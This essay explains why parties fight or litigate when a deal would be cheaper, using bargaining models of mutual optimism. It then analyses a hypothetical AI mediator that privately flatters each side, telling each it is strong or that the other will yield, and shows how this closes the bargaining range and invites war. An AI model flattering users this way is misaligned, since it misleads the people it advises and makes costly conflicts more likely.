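# Mutual Optimism, Bargaining Failure and the Flattering AI Mediator

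## Why do parties fight when a deal would cost both of them less?

Mutual optimism occurs when two parties to a dispute each estimate what they would get without a deal, and their estimates add up to more than the total available. Political scientists use it to explain why some wars begin, and scholars of law and economics use it to explain why some lawsuits go to trial, even though a deal would cost both sides less. A party that expects to do well in a fight demands more in negotiation, so when both expect to do well, there may be no offer that both would accept. An AI mediator that advises each party privately could feed this optimism or correct it.

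The political scientist James Fearon gave the puzzle its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fighting kills people and uses up wealth, so whatever division of territory a war ends in, both sides would have done better to agree on that division beforehand. This is true even for a winner who thinks the war was well worth fighting, because the same gains without the losses would have been better still. The puzzle is why two states that both foresee these losses fail to reach an agreement that avoids them. Some of the most familiar explanations of war don't answer this. The absence of a world government explains why nothing stops a state from attacking, but not why attacking should be better than bargaining. It is also not enough that each side expects to gain more from war than it loses, since a war can be worth fighting and still be worse than some available bargain.

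Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a piece of territory. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side the equivalent of 0.1. A's expected payoff from war is therefore 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and B's is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. These figures are their minimum terms. A party's minimum terms are the worst deal it would accept, which equals what it expects to win by fighting (or going to court) minus the cost. Since B will refuse anything under 0.3, A can have at most 0.7. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both states better off than war would, and these deals make up the bargaining range. Its width, 0.2, is the sum of the two costs, which is the value a war would destroy. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>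 to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lectures on theories of war, draws two less obvious consequences. First, the range does not depend on who holds the territory now. If A currently holds 0.8, B would rather fight than live with the remaining 0.2, but A would rather give up some land than fight, so the border ought to move without a war. Second, a state that is certain to lose still has something to bargain with. Even if A's chance of victory were 100%, A would accept as little as 0.9, because B could inflict losses on A in a war. On this account, neither grievance nor weakness is enough to explain why anyone fights.

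The result depends on three assumptions: there is a true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it; the parties do not prefer risk; and they can divide the prize. The third seems the easiest to challenge, because some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be split. Fearon accepts that this could prevent a deal but doubts that it matters much in practice. States can trade one issue against another or pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts that they could not split. When states fail to find such a settlement, he suspects that the obstacle is usually domestic politics rather than the prize itself.

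### Disagreement about strength

The best-known answer to the puzzle predates Fearon's statement of it. In *The Causes of War*, first published in 1973, the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." He had looked at some three centuries of wars and was struck most by how optimistic leaders were at the start. According to a Hoover Institution review of the book, Blainey argues that war is highly likely when two nations quarrel over something vital and each expects an easy victory, and unlikely when neither is confident or both foresee a long struggle. In judging strength, leaders weigh not only armies but also factors such as the probable conduct of outside nations, unity at home, memories of the last war and the state of the economy. Once the fighting has shown which side is stronger, the two can agree on terms that they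 could not agree on before.

In the example above, if A and B were each certain of victory, each would hold out for 0.9, and no division of a prize of 1 could satisfy both. Milder disagreement narrows the range of acceptable deals without necessarily eliminating it. Blainey has kept to the thesis through later editions. In *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the 2025 fourth edition, Lehmann cites Vladimir Putin's expectation of a quick success in Ukraine in 2022 as a classic case of unjustified optimism. However, the example shows optimism on only one side, and the thesis requires it on both.

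Fearon accepts that conflicting estimates can eliminate the bargaining range, but he argues that Blainey's explanation is incomplete. If two states disagree about who would win, at least one of them is wrong, and both could gain by comparing what they know. Sharing their information would give them a common estimate, which would reveal the bargaining range and allow them to settle. So a disagreement about strength explains a war only if we can also explain why negotiations didn't resolve it.

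Mutual optimism might survive for several reasons. Leaders may get carried away by patriotic feeling, analysts with the same facts may reason differently about a very complicated question, or one side may know things that the other does not. Only the last is open to fully rational parties in Fearon's strict sense, which assumes that people with identical information reach identical beliefs, and theorists dispute whether even private information can lead such parties to war out of mutual optimism. Blainey relies heavily on irrational causes. He writes of moods with no basis in fact and, as Fearon notes, partly blames leaders' tendency to surround themselves with yes-men. Fearon concedes that ordinary limits on reasoning may explain more of these disagreements than secret information does. If secrets were the main source, leaders who met unexpected firmness in a crisis should have lowered their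 own estimates of victory, and he knew of no clear case in which they had.

Fearon's own explanation has two parts. One is that states have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. A state knows more than its rival does about its own troops, plans and willingness to suffer, but it can get a better deal by appearing strong. Suppose that B can announce how resolute it is before A decides what to demand. If A believed such announcements, B would make whichever one led to the smallest demand, whether or not it was true. A therefore learns nothing from them, and in Fearon's model it makes the same demand whatever B announces. To be believed, B has to do something that a weaker state would not dare to do, such as mobilising its army, and such steps themselves carry a risk of war.

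His example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 100%. Japan had better information, because it had good intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew about its own recent military reforms. Yet it could not use this information to bargain. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prevent it. Slantchev describes the same difficulty in Korea in 1950, when China secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into the country. If the Americans had seen those troops, they would probably have stayed in the south, but they might also have bombed them.

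The other part of Fearon's explanation is that parties may be unable to commit to a deal, even when they agree completely about the odds. Suppose that A's chance of victory is 60% today and both sides expect it to reach 90% within a few years. A can promise to remain content with a 0.6 share, but it will later be able to demand nearly everything, and no court will enforce the promise. B may then prefer to fight now, while its own chance is still 40%. A similar problem may have contributed to the Winter War of 1939. The Soviet Union wanted a few small islands from Finland, and the Finns feared that Stalin would use any concession to press for more. Better information about who would win does not solve this problem, so no theory of optimism can explain every war.

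### Lawsuits and strikes

The same structure appears wherever two parties can either agree or resort to something expensive. In a lawsuit, the trial takes the place of the war. The plaintiff will accept no less than the expected award (the award multiplied by the chance of winning it) minus the plaintiff's legal costs, and the defendant will pay no more than the expected award plus the defendant's legal costs. Bar-Gill (2002) observes in *The Success and Survival of Cautious Optimism* that a settlement saves both sets of costs, so parties who see the case alike always have a range to settle in. More than 90% of legal proceedings end in settlement. A publication of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, gives an example. If the plaintiff expects to clear $40,000 at trial and the defendant expects to lose $50,000, any settlement between those figures suits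 both. If the plaintiff instead expects to clear $50,000 and the defendant expects to lose only $40,000, no settlement will suit both.

Courts will generally enforce a settlement, so lawsuits, unlike wars, largely avoid the commitment problem. This makes them useful for studying optimism, because when talks fail, the parties' beliefs are a more likely cause. Bar-Gill argues that optimism makes a settlement less likely but tends to get the optimist better terms if the parties do settle, because a litigant who sincerely expects to win is harder to pressure. A client may therefore benefit from an inflated view of the case, up to a point, and may not much want to give it up.

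Explanations of strikes emphasize private information. In the model of Cramton and Tracy (2002), in *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes*, the firm knows how much its workforce is worth to it and the union does not. Every firm would like to claim that it cannot pay much. A firm for which this is true proves it by enduring a dispute that a more profitable firm would pay to end, and the union lowers its demands as the weeks pass. This account does not require anyone to be overoptimistic, so it is a real alternative to mutual optimism as an explanation of deadlock, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997, reprinted 2000), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, treat costly litigation, labour unrest and clashes between ethnic or religious groups as instances of a single unsolved puzzle. They point out that the information account is hard to test because researchers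 rarely have good measures of what the bargainers were uncertain about.

### A mediator who talks to each side alone

Suppose the two sides bring in a mediator, a third party who helps them negotiate but has no power to impose a result. The mediator meets each side privately, because a party might say in confidence what it would never tell its opponent, and a mediator who has heard both sides can know whether a bargaining range exists. Suppose also that the mediator is an AI system, and that each party relies on the AI's estimates of how a war or a trial would probably go and how much the other side would concede to avoid it.

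Such a mediator could go wrong through sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user more than the facts warrant. Blainey's yes-men each served one leader, but a sycophantic mediator would be a yes-man to both leaders at once, and neither would hear what it had told the other.

Flattery in a negotiation can carry two messages, which do different damage. One is "you are strong," which raises a party's estimate of its chances in a fight and so raises the minimum terms it will accept. If A comes to believe that it would win 75% of the time, when the true figure is 60%, it will refuse anything below 0.65, although it would have accepted 0.5 before.

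"They will yield" is a claim about the opponent's willingness to fight. It changes what A demands, but not the least A would accept. Suppose both sides agree that A has a 60% chance of winning, but A believes war would cost B 0.3 when it would actually cost B 0.1. A then thinks B would settle for 0.1, and demands 0.9. B's real minimum is 0.3, so B fights, even though some deals would have left both sides better off than war. Fearon uses this possibility against Blainey, since it shows that states can go to war even when they agree about their relative strength. Even a well-informed A faces a trade-off between risk and return. A generous offer is sure to succeed, while a harder one gains A more if B gives way but leads to war if B does not. An assurance that B will give way makes the harder offer look safer than it is.

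A party can hold one of the two beliefs or both. German leaders misjudged Russia's willingness to fight in July 1914. Their foreign secretary expected "some blustering" from Russia, and they gave little weight to the Russian warnings that followed. Russian leaders made both errors in 1904, when they expected to beat Japan and thought that Japan would not dare to attack.

A mediator might encourage both sides equally and consider this fair. A private assessment's tilt is the amount by which it overstates a party's prospects relative to the evidence. Equal tilts give neither A nor B an advantage in confidence over the other, so the errors might cancel and leave the chance of a deal about the same. But each party compares an offer only with its own inflated expectation, so the errors might instead add up.

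## Do two flattering assessments cancel out or add up?

If the parties reach a deal, equally flattering assessments cancel out and leave its terms about where they would have been anyway. But their effects on whether any deal is possible add up.

Let *p* be A's true chance of winning. In a private session the mediator tells A that its chance is *p* + *a*, where *a* is the tilt in A's assessment. In another private session it tells B that B's own chance is 1 − *p* + *b*, which amounts to telling B that A's chance is only *p* − *b*. Suppose that both take the mediator at its word, which fully rational parties might not do. A subtracts its cost of fighting and will accept nothing below *p* + *a* − *c*<sub>A</sub>. B wants to keep at least 1 − *p* + *b* − *c*<sub>B</sub> for itself, so the most it will concede to A is *p* − *b* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. A deal exists only if the least that A will accept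 is no more than the most that B will concede:

*p* + *a* − *c*<sub>A</sub> ≤ *p* − *b* + *c*<sub>B</sub>

The true odds appear on both sides and drop out, which leaves

*a* + *b* ≤ *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>

Two flattering assessments add up. Flattering A raises the least A will accept, and flattering B lowers the most B will concede, so both narrow the bargaining range. A range remains only if the two tilts together do not exceed the two sides' combined costs of fighting.

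The terms of a deal behave differently. If the parties split the range evenly, A's share is the midpoint:

*p* + (*a* − *b*)/2 + (*c*<sub>B</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>)/2

Here the tilts have opposite signs, so they cancel when they are equal in size. Bar-Gill derives the same pair of results for lawsuits. In his model, the plaintiff overestimates the plaintiff's chance of winning and the defendant underestimates it. A settlement is possible only if the two biases add up to no more than the total legal costs divided by the award.

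The table applies the formulas to the earlier example, in which A's true chance is 0.6 and fighting costs each side 0.1. All the worked numbers in this section are hypothetical.

| A's tilt | B's tilt | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Width of range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.55 | no range | none |
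| 0.15 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.675 |
| 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Two tilts of 0.05 halve the range but leave its midpoint at 0.6. Anyone who judged the mediator by its settlements would find them fair, because the damage would appear only in how often talks failed.

With tilts of 0.15 each, A holds out for 0.65 and B will concede no more than 0.55. Splitting the savings from avoiding war evenly would have given them 0.6 and 0.4. War gives them, on average, 0.5 and 0.3, so each has lost 0.1 by believing the mediator. Seabury and Talley (2003), in *Private Information, Self-Serving Biases, and Optimal Settlement Mechanisms*, distinguish litigants' real gain from settling, which is the cost of the trial, from their perceived gain, which is that cost minus both biases. Here the real gain is 0.2 and the perceived gain is 0.2 − 0.3, or −0.1, so fighting looks better to A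 and B than settling.

If the mediator flatters only A, a deal is still possible, but only between 0.65 and 0.70, and A's share at the midpoint rises from 0.6 to 0.675. Bar-Gill's *The Evolution and Persistence of Optimism in Litigation* (2006) calls optimism a commitment device because it gives sincere optimists this advantage in bargaining. Each side would therefore gain from being the only one to overestimate its chances, but the gain disappears once the other side does too.

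Bar-Gill's earlier paper models where this incentive leads. He imagines a large population of litigants or lawyers who meet in random pairs, with those who do better gradually displacing those who do worse. Realists are displaced because slightly optimistic lawyers settle the same cases on better terms, and extreme optimists are displaced because they keep going to trial. If everyone ends up with the same bias, the only stable level is half of total costs divided by the award, which in the example is 0.1 each. A then demands at least 0.6 and B concedes at most 0.6, so the settlement range shrinks to a single point. This is a theoretical result about a simplified market, but if experienced lawyers have drifted anywhere near that level of optimism, they have already removed most of the settlement range, and a little flattery from a mediator could be enough to prevent a deal.

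In the last row of the table, the mediator makes the same large mistake with both sides, telling each that A's chance is 0.75. That is a tilt of 0.15 for A and −0.15 for B, so the range moves up but keeps its full width of 0.2. The parties can settle as easily as before, but a settlement at the midpoint leaves B with 0.25, less than the 0.3 it would have got on average by fighting. The range narrows only to the extent that the two assessments contradict each other. A bad forecast that both sides share therefore makes a deal easier to reach than two more accurate forecasts tilted in opposite directions.

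The cancellation is also the less robust of the two results, because it depends on an even split. Bar-Gill assumes equal bargaining power for simplicity. If A can instead make a final offer and knows exactly how much B will concede, A takes everything up to B's limit, *p* − *b* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Only B's tilt then affects the terms. With tilts of 0.05 each, A gets 0.65 instead of the 0.70 it would get without them, so equal flattery moves the terms in B's favour. The condition for a deal to exist is the same whoever has the bargaining power.

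### How much flattery a dispute can absorb

Since *p* drops out of the condition, a given pair of tilts hinders settlement as much in a one-sided dispute as in an even one. Seabury and Talley use this feature to test whether optimism or private information better explains why cases go to trial. In 1975 California capped awards for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases at $250,000. If private information sends cases to trial, the cap should change the mix of cases that juries hear, and plaintiffs should win less often. If optimism alone is responsible, the mix should stay the same, because the strength of a case does not affect whether it settles. Seabury and Talley compared jury verdicts in San Francisco and in Cook County, Illinois, from 1960 to 1999, and their preliminary results fit the optimism model better. This evidence is weak because the optimism model predicts no change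 in the win rate, and a study can also fail to find a change because its data are too noisy.

If a mediator tells both sides that their evidence is a bit better than it looks and leaves them to work out the odds, the danger is greatest in close cases. Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* reviews a model that George Priest and Benjamin Klein published in 1984. In that model a case sits somewhere on a line, the plaintiff wins if it lies beyond a legal threshold, and each party estimates its position with some error. Suppose the plaintiff places the case exactly on the threshold and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower (a standard deviation measures the typical size of the errors). The plaintiff then puts the chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%, a gap of 34 percentage points. If both place the case two standard deviations lower still, they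 disagree about the facts as much as before, but their estimates fall to about 2% and 0.1%. If a trial costs 20% of the award, the parties cannot settle in the first situation but can easily settle in the second.

The other side of the condition is the cost a deal would save. Klerman and Lee subtract the cost of settling from the cost of trial, since a settlement that takes months of lawyers' time saves less than one that takes an afternoon. They also point out that a plaintiff whose lawyer takes a fixed third of any recovery pays that third whether the case settles or not. Such a plaintiff saves no legal fee by settling, so most of the savings that make a deal possible have to come from the defendant's costs.

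Whether overconfident parties can settle also depends on who pays the legal costs. Under the American rule, each side pays its own. Under the British rule, the loser pays both sides' costs, so more money depends on who wins, and overconfidence is more likely to prevent a settlement. If the award is $100,000 and total costs are $20,000, then by Bar-Gill's formulas the parties can settle under the American rule as long as their biases sum to no more than 20 percentage points. Under the British rule, the limit is about 17 points ($20,000 divided by $120,000).

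A mediator can narrow the range without mentioning the odds at all. If it tells A that the war will cost A 0.05, when it will really cost 0.1, A's minimum terms rise from 0.50 to 0.55. That is exactly what a tilt of 0.05 would have done. If A understates its own cost by *u* and B understates its own by *v*, the condition becomes

*a* + *b* + *u* + *v* ≤ *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>

Assessments that make fighting look more attractive add up. Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* lists the cost and length of the fighting, along with the chance of victory, among the things that shape a state's expectations. "Your allies will stand by you" and "it will be over quickly" can each use up part of the bargaining range. If the mediator persuaded both sides that fighting would cost them nothing, the range would have no room for even a small exaggeration of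 their chances of winning.

A flattering remark also matters more when it concerns a fact that strongly affects the odds of winning. Slantchev considers two sides who disagree about a single fact, such as whether an untested technology works. In his model, war follows if the extent of the disagreement, multiplied by the difference the fact would make to the odds, exceeds the total costs of war. Suppose that A has a new missile. A wins with probability 0.8 if the missile works and 0.4 if it doesn't. The evidence supports an even chance that it works, which makes A's true chance of winning 0.6. The mediator tells A that the missile is 80% likely to work and tells B that it is 20% likely. The disagreement of 0.6 times the difference of 0.4 is 0.24, which exceeds the total cost of 0.2, so there is no deal. If the missile could only have moved A's chance between 0.55 and 0.65, the same contradictory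 advice would have produced 0.06 and left most of the bargaining range open.

All this treats costs as fixed, but they may not be. Depoorter and De Mot (2022) argue in *Optimism & Expenditures* that optimistic litigants may spend more on a case because they think more is at stake. Higher spending makes a trial costlier, which widens the range and can outweigh the direct effect of the optimism. In the running example, tilts of 0.15 each would leave a narrow range if they led each side to plan on spending 0.16 instead of 0.1, since combined spending of 0.32 just exceeds the combined tilts of 0.30. This is a real objection to any claim that optimism always makes settlement less likely, but if these parties did fail to agree, they would waste 0.32 instead of 0.2.

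### Tilts on top of ordinary error

The condition so far sets a sharp threshold. If total costs are 0.2, a deal is possible when the tilts sum to 0.19 but not when they sum to 0.21. Real parties also make ordinary mistakes, some too hopeful and some too gloomy, and any tilt is added to those mistakes.

Suppose that each side's estimate contains a random error as well as any tilt, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed. Suppose also that the combined error, the amount by which chance alone pushes the two estimates apart, has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, which corresponds to about 0.07 for each party. Total costs are again 0.2. With no tilt, the range disappears only when the combined error exceeds two standard deviations, which happens about 2% of the time. With a summed tilt of 0.1, or 0.05 for each side, an error of one standard deviation is enough,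 and the failure rate rises to 16%. With a summed tilt of 0.2, half of all disputes have no range.

So a tilt that the condition appears to permit can still make failure much more likely. Tilts of 0.05 each use up only half the room, yet they multiply failures by about seven. That first 0.1 of summed tilt adds 14 percentage points to the failure rate, and the next 0.1 adds 34, because the tilts use up the margin that would have absorbed honest mistakes. Bar-Gill's evolutionary model shows something similar when he adds noise to the defendant's estimate. If the noise is slight, less optimistic litigants displace those who have used up the whole range, because the room they leave lets them settle despite small errors, but more optimism survives when the noise is large, since the parties will often fail to settle anyway.

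The example assumes that the two sides' errors are independent. If both rely on the same mistaken report about A's army, the mistake moves both estimates in the same direction and the gap between them does not change. Two parties who consult one mediator might share more of their errors than parties who consult different advisers, which would help them settle. But a mediator that tilts its assessment towards whoever is listening moves the estimates apart every time. The example also works only for middling odds such as 0.6. As Klerman and Lee point out, errors of a fixed size in both directions make no sense when the true chance is close to 0 or 1, because some estimates would fall below 0 or above 1.

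These failure rates are probably also too low because they count only the disputes in which no acceptable deal exists. Even when one does exist, a party may ask for too much. Klerman and Lee note that the parties are bound to end up at trial if there is no range of acceptable deals, but that it is much less obvious that they will settle whenever there is one.

### "They will yield"

An assurance that the other side will give way encourages a party to ask for too much. Slantchev and Tarar analyse the choice of how much to ask for with a simple model in which one state (here called A) makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and the other (B) either accepts it or fights. B is either strong, with a chance *p*<sub>h</sub> of winning, or weak, with a lower chance *p*<sub>w</sub>. B knows which it is, but A knows only that B is strong with probability *q*.

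Two offers are worth considering. The generous one gives B *p*<sub>h</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>, which is just enough to satisfy a strong B, so B accepts it in either case. The hard offer gives B *p*<sub>w</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>, which a weak B accepts and a strong B answers with war. Choosing between them is the risk-return trade-off. If B is weak, generosity costs A an unnecessary *p*<sub>h</sub> − *p*<sub>w</sub>. If B is strong, generosity saves A the value that war would have destroyed, *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, since A concedes only what B would have expected from fighting and keeps the rest. A should therefore be generous when *q* is above the threshold

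*k* = (*p*<sub>h</sub> − *p*<sub>w</sub>) / (*p*<sub>h</sub> − *p*<sub>w</sub> + *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>)

and should take the risk when it is below.

Let a strong B win with probability 0.7 and a weak B with probability 0.4, and let war cost each side 0.1. Then *k* is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The generous offer gives B 0.6 and leaves A with a certain 0.4. The hard offer gives B 0.3. A weak B accepts it, which leaves A with 0.7, but a strong B fights, which leaves A with an expected 0.2. Suppose the chance of a strong B, given the evidence, is 0.7. The hard offer is then worth 0.35 to A on average, less than 0.4, so A offers 0.6 and there is peace. Then the mediator tells A that B is probably bluffing, and A lowers its estimate to 0.5. The hard offer now seems to be worth 0.45, so A offers 0.3. Since B is still strong with probability 0.7, the chance of war rises from zero to 70%.

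A's average payoff has fallen from 0.4 to 0.35. A strong B loses nothing, since war gives it the same 0.6 that A would have offered, but a weak B now accepts 0.3 instead of 0.6. Together the two sides lose 0.14 on average, which is the 0.2 that a war destroys multiplied by the 70% chance of war.

A deal was still available throughout. With its lowered estimate of B, A puts its own chance of winning at 0.45, so its minimum terms are 0.35. A strong B needs 0.6. These minimums add up to 0.95, which is less than 1, so both sides would prefer some divisions to war, but A gambles on getting better terms. Satisfying the condition on summed tilts is therefore necessary for peace but does not guarantee it.

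The size of the shift in A's estimate matters less here than whether it crosses the threshold at which A changes its offer. If the evidence supports a 0.95 chance of a strong B and flattery lowers A's estimate to 0.65, A still makes the generous offer. If flattery lowers the estimate from 0.61 to 0.59, A switches to the hard offer and risks war. A mediator that shades its advice only slightly therefore can't be sure the effect will be slight unless it knows how close the party is to the threshold.

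In Slantchev and Tarar's model, war happens only when both sides are optimistic, which means that A's estimate of *q* is below the threshold and B is actually strong. B's confidence is then accurate, so one mistaken party is enough for war. Flattering B as well makes war more likely. Suppose the mediator persuades a weak B that its chance of winning is 0.7. If A has an accurate view and offers 0.6, B still accepts. But if the mediator has also told A that B will yield, A offers 0.3 and B refuses whether it is strong or weak. War is now certain, whereas flattering A alone produced it 70% of the time and flattering B alone never did.

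Slantchev and Tarar's version concerns B's military strength, so a mediator who says that B is weak also raises A's view of its own chances. A claim about only B's willingness to fight can also lead A to demand more, even if A's view of its chances stays the same. Suppose again that both sides agree that A has a 60% chance of winning, but A is unsure whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. A can demand 0.7, which B will accept in either case, or 0.9, which B will accept only if its cost is high. War would give A 0.5. Demanding 0.9 is better for A if the chance that B's cost is low, and that B would therefore fight, is below one half. A mediator who lowers A's estimate of that chance from 0.6 to 0.4 therefore leads A to demand 0.9.

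If B can be only strong or weak, its refusal corrects A's optimism, because only a strong B refuses the hard offer. With more possibilities, one refusal may not be enough. Slantchev and Tarar give an example in which B's chance of winning is 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, war costs each side 0.1, and A assigns a probability of one third to the middle case. Suppose A puts the chance of the strongest B at 0.35. Its best opening offer is 0.15, which only the weakest B accepts. A refusal rules out the weakest B and raises the probability of the strongest to about 0.51. If A could then make one final offer, it would offer the 0.65 that guarantees peace only if that probability were above 0.56. It would therefore offer 0.4, and the strongest B would fight.

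### When flattery does no harm

The most obvious case is a dispute that would be very costly to fight. A probability can't exceed 1, so A's tilt can be at most 1 − *p* and B's at most *p*, for a total of at most 1. If the total cost of a war is greater than the value of the prize, flattery about the odds cannot close the bargaining range. High costs also discourage gambling. In the take-it-or-leave-it example, raising the cost from 0.1 to 0.3 for each side lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.33, so a flattered A who thinks the chance of a strong B is 0.5 still makes the generous offer. This protection depends on the parties knowing the costs, and a mediator who plays down the costs removes it.

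Encouragement can also help a party that is too pessimistic. Suppose that A's true chance is still 0.6 but A believes it is 0.4, while B overrates its own chance by 0.2. With costs of 0.1 each, A will accept anything above 0.3 and B will concede up to 0.5. If they settle at 0.4, A gets less than the 0.5 it could have expected from fighting. As Bar-Gill notes, a pessimist can accept a settlement that is worse than a trial, even after counting the trial's cost. A mediator who raised A's estimate to 0.6 would be correcting an error, whatever its motive. But it would also leave almost no bargaining range, since A would now require at least 0.5 and B would still concede no more than that. A's pessimism had offset B's overconfidence, so to protect A without endangering the deal, the mediator would have to correct B as well.

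Some praise has no bearing on the odds, the costs or the other side's resolve. Telling A that it has argued well, or been patient under provocation, changes none of the numbers in the condition, so the range and the best offer stay the same. Telling A that its cause is just may be equally harmless in a war. It is riskier in a lawsuit, because the judge is supposed to find for the party in the right, so a plaintiff who is told it is right can easily conclude that it will win.

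## Would rational parties see through the flattery?

All of this assumes that each party believes what the mediator tells it. A rational party would also learn from its opponent. If A expects to win a war and then finds that B is ready to fight one, A has reason to wonder what B knows. Some theorists argue that two parties who reason this way can never go to war out of mutual optimism. If they are right, flattery should do such parties much less harm than the formulas suggest.

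### What an opponent's confidence reveals

In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), the political scientists Fey and Ramsay illustrate the argument with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. Each then decides whether to bet on having the higher number. If both bet, the winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

Suppose Alice rolls a 4. Judging by her own die alone, she likes the bet, since a 4 beats three of the numbers Bob might have and loses to only two. But Bob, reasoning the same way, would bet only with a 4 or more, and a 4 can at best tie against those numbers. So Alice should decline with a 4, and so should Bob. Each would then bet only with a 5 or a 6, so a 5 can at best tie, and both should decline with a 5 as well. A player with a 6 can then expect only to tie with another 6 and pay the fee. Rational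 players therefore never bet, whatever they roll.

The reasoning goes back to a theorem on "agreeing to disagree" that Robert Aumann published in 1976. It concerns two people with a common prior, meaning that they start from the same beliefs and come to differ only because they receive different information. Their estimates of a probability must be equal if those estimates are common knowledge, which means that both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. If the estimates differed, at least one person would be failing to use what the other's estimate reveals. Economists have similarly concluded that two such people cannot have common knowledge that both expect to gain from trading a risky asset, because one person's eagerness to sell is a reason for the other not to buy.

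An example shows how this might prevent a war. Suppose a settlement would give each side 0.5, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. B is either strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.2 chance. B knows which it is, but A knows only that B has a one in four chance of being strong. A therefore estimates its own chance of winning at 0.65, so it expects 0.55 from war, more than the settlement would give it. If B is strong, it expects 0.7 from war. Both sides then expect to do better by fighting, and their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1.45.

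Suppose also that war happens only if both sides stand firm, and that either side can have the settlement by asking for it. A weak B would ask for it, since it would get only 0.1 from war. A's decision therefore affects the outcome only when B is strong, and in that case A gets 0.1 from war or 0.5 from the settlement. So A asks for the settlement and there is no war. A can reach this decision without new information about B's army, by working out what B's willingness to fight would imply about its strength.

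Fey and Ramsay prove that the same thing happens with any number of states and almost any pattern of private information. They assume a common prior, a war that wastes something, and a settlement that either side can choose even when the other stands firm. They also assume that war is a public event, so that on its eve both sides know it is coming and the fact is common knowledge. Now take all the circumstances in which war would occur. If A is willing to fight in every one of them, A's average chance of winning across them must be at least as large as its average share of the settlement plus its average cost of war. The same must hold for B. The two sides' true chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares of the settlement, so adding the two conditions gives

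1 ≥ 1 + the average total cost of war

which is impossible if war costs anything. Two sides cannot both be right, on average, that they would gain from a wasteful war, and rational parties with a common prior are right on average. A tilt that a party simply believes breaks the connection between its estimate and the true odds, which is why the calculations for trusting parties came out differently.

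The theorem also holds under some kinds of bad reasoning. Leaders may ignore unwelcome news. They may also take information at face value, learning from a report when it arrives but drawing no conclusion when it doesn't. Neither habit is enough to produce a war from mutual optimism. But the theorem does not cover leaders who believe false reports. Fey and Ramsay note that a leader who is certain to lose, but has ruled that possibility out, may well fight. A party that believes a mediator's false assurance of victory is in that position.

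Another of their examples involves no false belief. A country would win a war in one situation and lose in two others, with an overall chance of winning of 3/7, or about 43%. In each losing situation, the country correctly rules out the other losing situation but still considers the winning one possible, which puts its chance at 60%. So in every situation it thinks its chance is at least 60%, while its opponent puts its own at 57%. If the costs are small enough, both may prefer war to a settlement. A mediator could produce this pattern without lying, by always reminding a party of its best case and dismissing whichever bad cases don't apply.

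### Can one side impose peace?

Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Online Appendix for "Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War"*, call the proof's logic impeccable. They object to its assumption that either side can have the settlement just by asking for it, because this lets one state impose peace on another that would rather fight.

To show what is wrong with this, Slantchev and Tarar consider two states that have an even chance of winning and would each lose 0.25 in a war. War is therefore worth 0.25 to each. If the settlement gives the first state 0.8 and the second 0.2, the second would rather fight. Under Fey and Ramsay's assumptions there is still no war, because the first state asks for the settlement and the second must accept it. Neither state is uncertain about anything, so what they infer from each other cannot explain the absence of war. Slantchev and Tarar remark that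 if the world worked this way, the United States could have won the later phase of the Iraq war by declining to fight the insurgents.

The two-state example has the same weakness. A would ask for the settlement even if it saw only a one-in-a-thousand chance that B was strong, because by standing firm it gains nothing against a weak B and loses 0.4 against a strong one. A's optimism makes no difference to its choice. Slantchev and Tarar show that a small change makes it matter. If a weak B that backs down after A has stood firm gets 0.3 instead of 0.5, A gets 0.7. Standing firm is then worth 0.55 to A on average, compared with 0.5 for asking, so A stands firm and there is war whenever B is strong. Any reward for standing firm against a weak B, however small, has this effect if A is confident enough. A reward of 0.01 would be sufficient if A put the chance of a strong B below about 2.4%.

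Fey and Ramsay had excluded such rewards on purpose, since they can cause war even when nobody is uncertain. For example, if a side that stands firm takes everything from a side that negotiates, both may stand firm whatever they know about each other. That is a good reason to be careful with such rewards, but in the example of A and B, the war depends on A's confidence that B is weak. If A knew whether B was strong, the two would settle in either case.

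The other line of dispute concerns the last moment before a war. In their 2007 article, Fey and Ramsay argue that the wars in take-it-or-leave-it models result from the rules of those models. B reveals that it is strong by refusing a hard offer, and A would then like to offer more, but the rules do not allow it. Slantchev and Tarar, who use such a model to show that war occurs exactly when both sides are optimistic, respond that if A could always prevent an attack by continuing to talk, it would never concede anything. It could reject every demand, reopen the talks each time B decided to attack, and keep the status quo forever. A state has to offer acceptable terms only because its opponent can at some point stop talking and fight.

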